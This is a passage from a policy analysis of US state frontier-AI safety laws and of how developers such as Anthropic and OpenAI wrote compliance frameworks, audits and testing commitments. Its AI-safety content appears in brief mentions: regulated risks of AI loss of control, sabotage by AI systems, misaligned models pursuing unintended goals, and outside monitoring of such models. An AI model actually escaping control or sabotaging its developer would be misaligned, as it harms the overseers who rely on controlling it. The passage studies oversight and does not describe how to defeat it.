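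FAIR Institute's *Academic Study Uncovers How Legal Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* reports that some lawyers said they tried to prevent risk assessments that showed glaring weaknesses, for instance with red labels. Lawyers therefore affected security work before breaches as well as after them. When investigators did write a report, lawyers often told them to leave out wording such as references to best practices, according to the technology site The Stack. Such wording could help a plaintiff argue that the company knew what it should have done. Leaving it out gave the engineers who had to fix the system less information. Schwarcz and colleagues conclude that these legal concerns significantly weaken companies' ability to learn from attacks and prevent new ones.

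This evidence is more persuasive than the consultation answers because the lawyers were describing conduct that reflects badly on them. But their main concern was the risk of lawsuits. A breach notice adds to that risk by alerting potential plaintiffs, though many breaches would become known anyway. Lawyers who spoke to Low thought reporting rules reduced secrecy, since a company has to disclose the facts whatever its lawyers prefer.

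The pressure on records has probably grown since. *Privilege Under Pressure*, a 2025 note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, warns that recent court decisions have made breach documents harder to protect and advises companies to consider managing who receives updates on an investigation. *Spurred By Data Breaches, CLOs Are Increasing Cybersecurity Leadership Role* (O'Malley, 2025) reports from a survey of corporate lawyers that chief legal officers are also taking a larger part in security strategy. That trend followed the 2022 conviction of Uber's former security chief for concealing a breach.

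A large AI developer must publish a summary of its test results, so it can't avoid writing them down entirely. But it could still keep the internal report vague. If a lawyer removes the sentence explaining how close a model came to a dangerous threshold, the executives deciding whether to release the model may never find out.

### How to measure diversion

The share of time that goes to compliance is a poor measure of what security loses. A fair one would be

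*diversion = hours of protective work without the law − hours of protective work with it*

Suppose a security team works 1,000 hours a month, all of it protective, and a new law creates 300 hours of compliance work.

| Invented example | Company hires for 200 of the hours | Company hires nobody |
|---|---|---|
| Total hours | 1,200 | 1,000 |
| Share spent on compliance | 25% | 30% |
| Compliance hours that also find or fix weaknesses | 150 | 30 |
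| All protective hours | 1,050 | 730 |
| Change in protective work | Up 5% | Down 27% |

A survey of compliance time would show almost no difference between these companies. To tell them apart, a researcher would need time records, sorted by task, from before and after a law took effect, and the same records from companies the law didn't cover. The researcher would also have to check the quality of the work, since testing achieves little if nobody acts on the results.

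None of these interviews or consultation answers provides such a measure. Murciano-Goroff's server data, which show slightly newer software in California after its breach law, come closer because they record work that companies did. They show that the law didn't reduce software updating, but not what other work the staff stopped doing.

Without data on the hours spent on each kind of work, the evidence supports only a rough pattern. Security officers' work shifted towards protection when companies had to assess their own risks and someone outside the company could challenge the assessment. It shifted towards record-keeping when a rule specified the paperwork or when several people asked about the same controls.

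| Kind of duty | What staff described | Nearest part of the AI laws |
|---|---|---|
| Announce failures to the public | More authority and new controls | Transparency reports, though these cover tests and not failures |
| Notify unless the data is encrypted | Much more encryption, less attention to other threats | None |
| Assess risks and follow a security programme | More reliance on experts | The framework, though the developer sets its own standard |
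| Meet detailed registration rules | Attention to formalities | Registration in New York and Illinois |
| Answer several regulators about one risk | Time and money taken from security | Separate filings in each state |

The evidence in the first and third rows comes from a few dozen people at large or well-regarded organisations, and the evidence in the last row comes mostly from trade bodies. The second row is the most reliable because the officers could say what they had bought and why.

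### The nearest jobs at an AI developer

At a frontier developer, the evaluation staff, who design and run the tests, are the closest equivalent to security engineers. The policy staff, who write the framework and deal with governments, are more like privacy officers. Lawyers do much the same job in both places, including checking documents for what they might reveal in court.

The head of evaluations at an AI company might use a state law as the security chiefs of 2007 did, by telling executives that the company has promised to run a test and must now pay for it. This would matter most where evaluators had been losing such arguments. The law would add little at a company that already gave them staff and a say over releases.

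Waldman's interviews suggest that policy staff could write a thoughtful framework that the evaluators hardly read, just as privacy officers set policies that never reached the engineers. A frontier developer trains only a few major models a year, so the two groups may work together more easily than they would at a company with hundreds of products. But a tester who gets the same question from three states, an auditor and the company's lawyers has the same problem as the security chief who was swamped after the SEC's rule.

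Interviews with evaluation staff could resolve some of these uncertainties at fairly low expense. The most useful questions would be which tests they have added or dropped since January 2026, who asked for each change, and whether they have ever been told to leave a result out of a report.

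## How the AI bills changed on their way into law

Earlier bills in California and New York would have made developers assess their models or hold back dangerous ones. Both states dropped those duties before their laws took effect. The drafts show when each duty was removed and what replaced it, but seldom why.

### California's first bill

State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047 would have covered models that took 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of Wiener's second bill, also describes the first. Under SB 1047, a developer would have had to:

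- assess before release whether the model could cause or materially enable critical harm, and keep the results
- withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk
- be able to shut the whole system down
- hire an outside auditor to check its compliance

A new state board would have set auditing standards. If a model killed or injured people, damaged property or put the public in imminent danger, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train it, or 30% for a repeat offence. For a model trained with $100 million of computing, a first offence could bring a penalty of up to $10 million.

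SB 1047 therefore required developers to assess their models, and a bad result could have prevented a release. This might have discouraged developers from looking too hard for dangerous capabilities. The auditor could have limited this problem, but only if the board's standards covered how thoroughly developers tested.

Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the most expensive models, though smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied strict standards even to basic uses. The first objection can't explain why the testing duties disappeared, because SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only the largest models. Newsom also wanted rules that could keep pace with the technology. Under SB 53, a state department recommends changes to the definitions each year, but only the legislature can make them.

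### An audit that came and went

SB 53 did not originally require outside evaluation. Legislators added a requirement in July 2025 and removed it before the final version, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws and bills by the Washington think tank CSIS. The Assembly committee's analysis describes the removed clause as a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

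The committee says legislators narrowed the bill to address its opponents' concerns. Besides cutting the audit and the maximum penalty, they made several changes that limit what outsiders can learn about testing:

- Developers no longer have to publish risk assessments of models they use internally, and send the state confidential summaries instead.
- Some kinds of incident count only if they cause harm, which leaves out near misses.
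- Contractors lost whistleblower protection, which matters if a developer hires contractors to run tests.
- The revenue threshold for the heavier duties rose from $100 million to $500 million, so fewer companies have to publish test results.

Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and Chamber of Progress opposed it, and three other business groups said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it further.

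### New York adopts California's text

As first proposed, New York's RAISE Act also required outside auditors, who would have reported to the attorney general every year, according to *The RAISE Act*, an article by MultiState, a firm that tracks state legislation. CSIS reports that the requirement met fierce opposition and that the signed law left it out.

The version New York's legislature passed in June 2025 still barred developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains that the term meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

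An earlier text published by the New York State Senate came closer to requiring testing than anything now in force. It required a safety protocol that described the developer's testing procedure in detail, which a developer could hardly write without having such a procedure. The protocol also had to explain how the tests assessed whether the model could be misused, modified or run with more computing power, or could escape its developer's control. A biology team would probably have had to say whether its tests accounted for someone removing the model's refusals.

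Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) reports that Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, under an agreement to amend it. The state Senate passed the amendments by 58 votes to 1 in January 2026 and the Assembly passed them in March, according to PolicyRisk's *New York S 8828*. The amendments repealed the article that legislators had approved in June 2025 and replaced it with one that largely follows California's wording.

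Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* compares the June version of New York's RAISE Act with the amended version. The amendments removed the ban on deploying dangerous models and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones to $1 million and $3 million. But they also added a transparency report requirement, lowered the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 casualties to about 50, and added loss of control to the risks that the law covers.

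The Forum considers the new framework more prescriptive about governance and safeguards than the old protocol. The old protocol, however, was more specific about testing. The developer must describe in detail in the new framework how it defines and assesses its thresholds, but the law no longer lists what the tests should account for.

Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) write in *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California* that Hochul gave no public explanation for moving towards California's text. They think she probably did so because that text seemed less vulnerable to an industry backlash.

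### Illinois brings the audit back

Illinois legislators had several bills to choose from. One copied California so closely that it included a public computing cluster, renamed ILCompute. Another, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, combined third-party audits with rules for chatbots. SB 315 took most of its text from California and New York and added an audit requirement.

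The Illinois General Assembly's *Amendment to Senate Bill 315* (2026), dated May 11, contains an earlier version of the audit clause that became law. The Senate passed the bill with the revised clause ten days later, after four floor amendments.

| | May 11 version | Final law |
|---|---|---|
| First audits | 2027 | 2028 |
| Auditor's qualifications | None specified | Demonstrated competence, with access to technical experts in frontier model safety |
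| Auditor's independence | No detailed rules | No financial interest on either side; pay cannot depend on the result |
| What the auditor reports | Any noncompliance it identifies | Whether the developer "substantially complied", and any material deviations |
| Auditor's access | Unredacted materials as necessary | All materials reasonably necessary, though the developer may restrict copying and note-taking |
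| State's copy of the report | Redacted only where federal law requires | The developer may also redact trade secrets and other sensitive information |

Legislators tightened the rules on who can be an auditor but loosened those on what the auditor must report. For example, a developer might promise to run its biology trial on the final model but run it on a slightly earlier version. The May text would have required an auditor who noticed this to report it, but the final law allows the auditor to leave it out as immaterial.

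That leniency has one advantage, which is that a careful developer has less reason to replace precise promises with vague ones. Redacting the state's copy is harder to justify, because the attorney general may not see the detail needed to judge whether a lapse was small.

### Which duties survived

The states pulled one another in both directions, depending on the duty.

| Duty or rule | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 |
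|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown capability | Yes | No | No | No |
| Withhold dangerous models | Yes | No | Passed in June 2025, then removed | No |
| Outside audit | Yes | Added, then removed | Proposed, then removed | Yes |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | Yes, but not for contractors | Proposed, then removed | Yes |
| Loss of control as a defined risk | No | Yes | Added by the amendments | Yes |
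| Maximum first penalty | 10% of training compute cost | Cut from $10 million to $1 million | Cut from $10 million to $1 million | $1 million |

New York weakened its bill's penalties and its rules on releasing dangerous models to match California's. It also strengthened its provisions on loss of control to California's level. Illinois then went further than both states on audits. No state has brought back SB 1047's duty to assess a model before release.

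CSIS sees the same pattern more widely. It compared nine frameworks: these four bills, two pending ones in Michigan and Massachusetts, the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice, the commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024, and a proposal by Anthropic. It found that all nine require a developer to:

- maintain a safety framework
- publish it, sometimes with redactions
- assess the model's risks
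- reduce those risks

The third item overstates what the state laws require, because a developer has only to explain whether and how it assesses catastrophic risk.

The frameworks differ more in scope. SB 1047 would have imposed duties on operators of computing clusters as well as developers, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act cover only developers. The EU covers more risks than the American laws, including large-scale manipulation, and its strictest duties start at 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. CSIS cites May 2026 estimates that only three models exceed the American threshold and about fifteen fall between the two thresholds. The count of three is probably too low, since it includes no model from Anthropic or Google.

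EU rules also make it harder to measure the state laws' effects. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them but lets them do so internally. The voluntary code of practice also requires companies that sign it to get an outside evaluation, unless the model resembles one already considered safe or the developer can't find suitable experts. If a developer that has signed the code adds an outside test in 2026, it may be responding to the EU rather than to California.

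CSIS concludes that the most burdensome proposals failed, while more modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. It calls the shared measures a minimum common denominator that the interested parties could accept, and suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect" on later bills. This account fits New York well but Illinois much less, because Illinois adopted an audit requirement when it could have copied California's weaker text.

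Illinois restored the compliance audit that California had dropped, but it did not require outside testing of models. CSIS counts the Illinois audit as an example of independent experts testing models, although the audit covers only compliance with the law.

### Coordination, fragmentation or lobbying

According to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*, OpenAI has endorsed the shared template as the basis of a de facto national standard, which it calls "reverse federalism". To Dunne, the three states' laws also appear intentionally coordinated, with California contributing transparency, New York contributing incident reporting and an oversight office, and Illinois contributing the audit.

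The shared definitions and the ten identical framework topics are good evidence that states copied one another, but weaker evidence of a plan. New York's legislature passed a substantially different bill in June 2025, and the texts converged only after the governor intervened. Dunne's division of labour also oversimplifies the laws, because all three require both transparency and incident reports.

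Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, takes the opposite view in *New York’s AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation*. Omaar argues that even nearly identical laws make companies submit duplicate filings, pay separate fees and meet different deadlines, and that this duplication moves money from safety research to administration.

The texts support Omaar's point about duplication, since filing in one state doesn't satisfy another. But they can't show that the money comes out of safety research, and Omaar gives no cost figures. Phillips-Robins and Singer think the convergence has spared developers a substantial extra burden, which seems right as long as the laws stay this similar.

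New York rewrote its act before it took effect, and Illinois added an audit that neither earlier law had. Both changes came after Omaar also argued that standards can't improve over time because each state freezes a provisional judgment into law, and they count against that argument.

A third explanation is that industry weakened the laws. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lobbying weakened SB 53, and the Assembly committee's explanation for the cuts supports this. Most of the cuts the committee lists also favoured developers. The evidence for New York is less direct, but Phillips-Robins and Singer say many people saw the rewrite as a concession to the tech industry.

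Lobbying in California probably shaped New York's law too, because New York adopted California's version. Companies therefore had to win their main concessions only once. The drafts don't show whether a stronger bill without those concessions would have become law, but Newsom's veto of SB 1047 suggests that it might not have.

### The differences that remain

Most of the remaining differences affect paperwork, but a few could lead a developer to run a test it would otherwise have skipped.

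| Difference | Possible effect on testing |
|---|---|
| Illinois requires an audit | An auditor may find that a promised test never happened |
| New York requires a framework "in detail" | Developers may name tests they had left vague |
| New York can add reporting rules | New rules could require information about test methods |
| California and Illinois protect whistleblowers | An employee may report a skipped test |
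| Illinois may have some say over updates on internal-use risks | More frequent updates could prompt more frequent assessments |
| Incidents are due in 15 days in California and 72 hours elsewhere | None: only the deadline changes |
| Ownership statements are due yearly in Illinois and every two years in New York | None: only the form changes |
| Illinois requires machine-readable summaries | None: only the format changes |
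| Each state has its own office for reports | None: only the addressee changes |

The entry on internal-use risks is the least certain. All three laws let a developer propose its own schedule for these summaries. The final Illinois text, unlike the May version, adds that written updates should be "agreed upon by the Agency". If an agency insisted on frequent updates, it might get new assessments of models that the public never sees, or it might only get the same assessment with a new date.

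The whistleblower gap may also be smaller than it looks, because Phillips-Robins and Singer note that New York's existing employee protections may already apply to AI companies.

New York's law also differs from California's in applying only to models that a company develops or operates at least partly in the state. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks this gives New York's law a better chance of surviving a challenge under the dormant commerce clause, a constitutional doctrine that limits how far states can burden trade across their borders. New York's law adds little while California's is in force, because it imposes the same duties. But if a court struck down only California's, developers would still have to publish frameworks and keep their promises under New York's.

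### Following a federal standard instead

All three laws let a state office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document that developers may follow in place of some state duties. A developer that wants to use this option declares its intention to the state. If it then fails to meet the federal standard, it violates state law.

Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) explains that the clauses in California and New York apply only to incident reporting, while the one in Illinois also covers the framework and the audit. Phillips-Robins and Singer describe New York's clause more broadly, as covering the state's transparency standard. If Morrison Foerster is right, the California and New York clauses don't let a federal standard replace the testing commitments in a framework.

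Illinois made its clause both broader and more demanding during those ten days in May. The original version would have accepted a federal standard that was intended to address catastrophic risk and had equivalent incident reporting. The final law also requires the standard to include independent audits at least as strict as the state's, so a developer can't use a weak federal rule to avoid the audit.

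These clauses could create a testing duty. If a federal agency published non-binding guidance that met all the Illinois conditions and recommended an uplift trial before each release, a developer that chose to follow the guidance in Illinois would break state law by skipping the trial. Developers would probably choose the guidance only if it were easier to follow than the state's own rules, and they could later withdraw.

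The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is an obvious candidate to write such guidance because it already evaluates models before release. CSIS reports that CAISI has voluntary agreements to do so with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. These agreements provide for outside testing, which none of the three state laws requires.

### Sharing reports between states

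Each state will receive confidential reports that the others may not see. Narayan (2026), in *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, proposes that states exchange these reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use. The idea suits New York, whose AI office is part of its financial regulator. Narayan is particularly concerned about models that companies use internally, which sometimes have fewer safeguards than their public products.

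Sharing would let regulators compare what a developer told each of them, though it would add no duty to test. If a company described its assessment of an internal model as complete in one state and unfinished in another, officials could ask why. Small offices could also share the work of reading technical reports. Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that neither California nor New York has set out how officials should analyse these reports.

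The legal obstacles to sharing reports may be greater outside New York. The Illinois General Assembly allows officials to pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and "appropriate State agencies", which probably means agencies of Illinois. Only staff with a specific need to know can see reports on internal use. So New York could offer to share its reports and get little in return.

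### Preemption

Congress could make much of this irrelevant by overriding the state laws. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed ten-year ban on state AI legislation from a budget bill. In December, President Trump signed an executive order that set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal funding.

The order also directed the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard. Phillips-Robins and Singer doubt that the commission has the legal authority to override state AI laws. They note that a leaked draft of the order named SB 53 as an example of a burdensome law, but the published version didn't. Dunne says the order led several states to narrow or roll back AI legislation, but New York still completed its amendments and Illinois still passed SB 315.

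On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a more serious proposal, a draft of the Great American AI Act. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that the draft would bar states for three years from specifically regulating how companies develop AI models. States could still regulate how people use them. Trahan's office says the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards, though the draft does not distinguish between federalizing a law and preempting it.

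The draft would keep the central feature of the state laws, a framework that the developer writes for itself, but with much larger penalties of up to $1 million a day. In the earlier invented example, one enforcer with a 10% chance of catching a skipped trial imposed an expected cost of $2.1 million, less than the $3 million saved by skipping it. If the violation lasted 30 days and brought the maximum federal penalty, the expected cost would be $5 million. One federal law could then deter a developer from breaking a promise when one state law would not, although developers would have the same incentive to promise less.

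The draft's effect on testing depends mostly on its rules for outside reviewers. Dunne says that CAISI would license independent organisations to audit developers and that a third party would assess each system against safety requirements before it reached the market. If those reviewers had to test the model, the draft would do more for testing than any state law. If they only checked whether the developer had followed its own framework, it would mainly extend the Illinois approach nationwide.

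If federal law preempted the state laws without replacing them, developers could continue testing, but they would have no state-law duty to keep the promises in their frameworks. A company that cut a test to meet a release date would risk embarrassment more than a penalty.

Brad Carson, president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects that the House draft would turn today's minimum standard into a federal maximum. The history of these bills offers some support for his objection. If Congress had made SB 53 the only permitted standard when Newsom signed it, Illinois could not have added its audit the following year. California and Illinois impose a similar limit on their own cities, which cannot regulate frontier models, as the Assembly committee and Davis Wright Tremaine note.

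Congress had not passed a comprehensive AI law by September 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. If it enacted the House draft's three-year bar in early 2027, states could not strengthen their rules on model development until 2030, the year California's abandoned audits would have begun.

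## What developers wrote to comply, and what they test

Twelve companies had published a safety framework before California required one. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, lists them. They range from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to smaller developers such as Cohere and Magic. Anthropic said when it endorsed California's bill, SB 53, that the bill would formalise practices that Anthropic and many other companies already followed. A new test, threshold or outside check is therefore better evidence of the law's effect than a new framework, especially if the developer promised it in the document that the law enforces.

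### Which documents each developer has

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), a twice-yearly report card from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, lists the frameworks in force in June 2026 with their dates. Anthropic and OpenAI each have a voluntary policy and a separate document for regulators. The index lists no separate compliance document for the other three developers.

| Developer | Main safety policy | Separate document for the laws | New thresholds or checks in 2026 |
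|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, rewritten in February 2026 | Frontier Compliance Framework, December 2025 | Regular public risk reports, with outside review in some cases; a threshold for sabotage by AI systems |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Tiers for loss of control, mostly exploratory; outside assessors working on site from November |
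| Google | Frontier Safety Framework, updated in April 2026 | None listed | Coverage of manipulation, misalignment and internal use |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework, July 2025; Advanced AI Scaling Framework, April 2026 | None listed | Thresholds for loss of control; more internal and outside evaluations |
| xAI | Risk Management Framework, August 2025 | None listed | None listed |

Only Anthropic published its compliance document just before the law took effect. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that Anthropic was the first major developer to publish such a plan, on December 19. Google and Meta revised their frameworks in April, and OpenAI published its compliance document on May 28, nearly five months after the law took effect.

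### One text for California and Europe

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* serves as the company's frontier AI framework in California and as the public summary of the safety document it keeps under the EU's code of practice. OpenAI also writes one kind of report on each model for both mandates, and notes that Californian law calls it a transparency report. This is compliance convergence, at least in the documents, and it fits the higher of the two reuse rates in the earlier example of a developer facing three laws.

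Anthropic seems to have done the same. It says it will use its Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements". The extracts in the index use the European term "systemic risk" but define it partly by California's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

Several passages in OpenAI's document clearly come from one law or the other. Readers can use them to check whether a legal requirement led to a test.

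| Passage in OpenAI's document | Likely source | Testing that goes with it |
|---|---|---|
| Harm means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses | California | No lower capability thresholds |
| Loss of control includes acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did them | California | Three tiers, which OpenAI calls exploratory except for AI self-improvement |
| Harmful manipulation, such as influence operations | EU | No tiers; mainly monitoring after release |
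| A new risk assessment if a model's risks may no longer be acceptable | EU | A repeat assessment for models under the EU's AI Act |

Harmful manipulation is the clearest case of a requirement that has so far produced documentation but no test. The European code covers it, so OpenAI gives it a heading and a definition. OpenAI says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess this risk, and that monitoring after release may address it better than evaluations beforehand. That may well be right, since an influence operation depends on how people use a model at scale.

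California's lower threshold for harm also changed little. According to the index, harm counts as severe in the Preparedness Framework only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. The compliance document counts far smaller disasters, but its top capability threshold for cyberattacks is about as high. That tier is a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes the Preparedness Framework's "Critical" level in nearly the same terms. According to OpenAI's announcement (2026), this is because the new document applies "relevant parts" of the older approach to specific legal obligations.

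OpenAI made two fairly firm promises in the compliance document: to run a set of evaluations on the models it covers before release, and not to release a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. California's attorney general could bring a case if OpenAI skipped those evaluations. The second promise is harder to enforce because OpenAI decides what is acceptable, using what it calls a holistic judgment.

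The wording on outside experts is even weaker. OpenAI "may solicit and obtain" their input, which "may include" independent evaluators, so the company could keep this commitment without ever hiring one. SB 53's wording seems to allow this kind of literal compliance, although in practice OpenAI uses more outside testers than most of its competitors.

OpenAI says the document meets "baseline legal requirements" and leaves anything beyond them to the Preparedness Framework. The difference matters in a dispute. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, based its February complaint about the model GPT-5.3-Codex on a safeguard that is in OpenAI's older framework but not in the new one (Fortune, 2026).

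### Anthropic's two documents

Anthropic is the best case for studying the split between voluntary and binding promises, because it had the most detailed voluntary policy and wrote its compliance document before the law took effect. The table compares version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) with its Frontier Compliance Framework, using descriptions of the framework from the Future of Life Institute and Anthropic's announcement.

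| | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.0 (voluntary) | Frontier Compliance Framework (binding) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a catastrophe | Harms "such as existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems" | Large-scale harm, "including but not limited to" 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses |
| Risks | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; sabotage and loss of control |
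| Accepting a risk | Anthropic publishes its reasons for thinking the benefits justify the risk | Acceptability "depends on the scale and probability of harm" |
| Models used internally | Reports must cover any model "deploying for large-scale, fully autonomous research" | "Some internal uses of in-scope models may also be subject to these processes" |

The Midas Project thinks Anthropic kept its serious commitments out of the document it wrote to comply with the law. Gallagher, who sets out the group's findings in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, calls that document "significantly thinner". On this reading, the document defines tiers of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, and Anthropic's detailed promises stayed in a policy that the company can break without a penalty.

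Anthropic gives a different reason for having two documents. The scaling policy sets out what the company thinks best practice should be, even where that goes beyond or differs from the law, and the compliance framework covers what the law requires. In a footnote to the scaling policy, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and deals with statutory definitions elsewhere.

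The texts support the Midas Project on the main point. In its voluntary policy, Anthropic promises to maintain specific protections against non-novel biological weapons: filters on the model's output, controls on who can bypass those filters, and continual attempts to break them. Nothing quoted from the compliance framework is as specific. The framework's passage on internal use is especially weak. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they handle catastrophic risk from using their own models, and Anthropic answers partly that separate processes for some of those uses "are in development".

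But the compliance framework covers some risks that Anthropic's new scaling policy leaves out. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the Centre for the Governance of AI note that the new policy no longer covers radiological and nuclear risks or mentions cyber operations. The compliance framework covers all three, as does SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. The law may have kept some risks in a public document after Anthropic removed them from its own policy. The law probably isn't why testing continued, since Anthropic had strong reasons of its own to test its models' hacking skills in 2026.

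The documents can't show Anthropic's motive. It needed some separate text because its definitions differ from California's, but it could have copied its specific safeguards into that text instead of being vaguer about them. A company worried about penalties for small lapses would have left the specific safeguards out, given the incentive to promise less described earlier.

### The promise to pause

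Two months after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic dropped the best-known commitment in its scaling policy. Earlier versions set safeguards for each level of dangerous capability, and Anthropic said it would stop developing and deploying models if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. In version 3.0, Anthropic argues that if one developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development. It therefore turned its most demanding safeguards, such as security against theft by foreign governments, into recommendations for the whole industry.

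The change was smaller than it looked. Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and that a footnote in the old policy had already let it relax them if competitors did less. They still think dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking the promise would have drawn public scrutiny.

They prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep, partly because of the old policy's effect on testing. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, said, in a passage Gallagher quotes, that the old framework had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under that pressure, but his account shows how a strict promise can make the test that triggers it less reliable. Making the promise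 legally binding would have added to the pressure.

The pause commitment probably would not have survived in the binding document, because SB 53 lets a developer change its framework as long as it explains why. The law does ensure "these commitments can't be abandoned quietly", as Anthropic said in December, but it does not stop a company from abandoning them openly. When Anthropic later changed its voluntary policy, it published its reasons the same day.

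Anthropic added other commitments in the same rewrite. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months. The report covers its public models and some internal ones, explains how dangerous the company thinks they are, and gives its reasons for going ahead with them. Williams and Freund observe that the contents broadly resemble what SB 53 and the EU's code already require companies to send to regulators. The laws may have made these reports easier to produce, but both let a company keep much of that material confidential, so publishing it was Anthropic's choice.

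Anthropic also kept changing its thresholds. In February, its threshold for new kinds of biological weapon was a model that could significantly help a moderately resourced team with expert backing. By July, in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), it was a model that could stand in for one of perhaps a few hundred world-leading specialists. The new threshold is easier to test against but looks harder to reach. Californian law did not require Anthropic to justify the change, because the threshold is in its voluntary policy, but Anthropic promises to log every revision.

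In the July version, Anthropic also promises to commission a roughly yearly outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. Like the audit that Illinois will require from 2028, this review is limited to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The Illinois auditor will check a different document, though. If that document is Anthropic's compliance framework, Gallagher expects the company to pass because it wrote the framework to be easy to follow.

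### How reviewers graded the frameworks

For the July edition of its index, the Future of Life Institute gathered evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026. It used public documents and a survey, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and the Chinese company Z.ai answered. The index covers 37 indicators in six areas. Seven experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, gave each company a letter grade in the areas they knew best, and could weigh the indicators within each area as they liked.

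Two of the six areas bear directly on frameworks and testing.

| Developer | Safety frameworks | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | C+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ |
| Meta | C− | D+ |
| xAI | D | D− |

The other four companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, had no published framework, and all failed on risk assessment. So the companies with better frameworks also tended to have better evidence of testing. That could mean writing a framework improves testing, but a company that takes safety seriously would probably do both anyway.

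The reviewers most often complained that few of the frameworks' thresholds are quantitative, so outsiders can't tell what result would trigger stronger safeguards. They also found that few companies say who can stop a release. OpenAI's leadership can override its safety advisers, and Google had no internal or external audit of its framework.

No company had run a human uplift trial on the flagship model that the index examined. OpenAI's threshold for biological weapons is whether a model gives people with basic training meaningful help beyond the tools available in 2021. An uplift trial would measure that directly, but companies rely mostly on less demanding exams and expert testers. Six months after SB 53 took effect, neither it nor the European code had led any of these companies to run an uplift trial on those models, as far as public evidence shows.

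The reviewers also found that almost no company gets an independent review of its evaluations, and that some developers pay the evaluators who assess them. OpenAI said its external testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". It was the only company to disclose this timing, so the others may do no better.

The grades deserve some caution because reviewers could not verify what companies reported, and a company that tests well but publishes little would score badly. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for tighter control of AI. One of its indicators is whether a company endorsed a statement on superintelligence, which measures agreement with a political position more than safety practice, but this indicator does not affect the two areas in the table.

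The International AI Safety Report 2026, a more neutral source written with guidance from more than 100 experts in 30 countries, reaches a similar view of the frameworks. According to Gallagher, it found that their effectiveness remained uncertain and that outsiders had done little to assess whether companies followed them.

### Where outsiders compared promises with conduct

Outsiders can check Anthropic's risk reports only as far as the company lets them. In the July version of its policy, Anthropic promises to write candid reports and put significant effort into investigating the case for risk, including the risk from misaligned models, which pursue goals their developers did not intend. But Anthropic can remove trade secrets and other sensitive material from the public version, so anyone who grades the company only on published documents may rate it too highly. Williams and Freund object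 that the reports still rely largely on the company's own account.

METR also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, and these led METR to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who graded Anthropic on published documents alone would therefore have rated it too highly, even though Anthropic publishes more than most developers. None of the state laws requires a review like this. Anthropic's policy requires a full outside review only when a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and omits information important for judging the risk.

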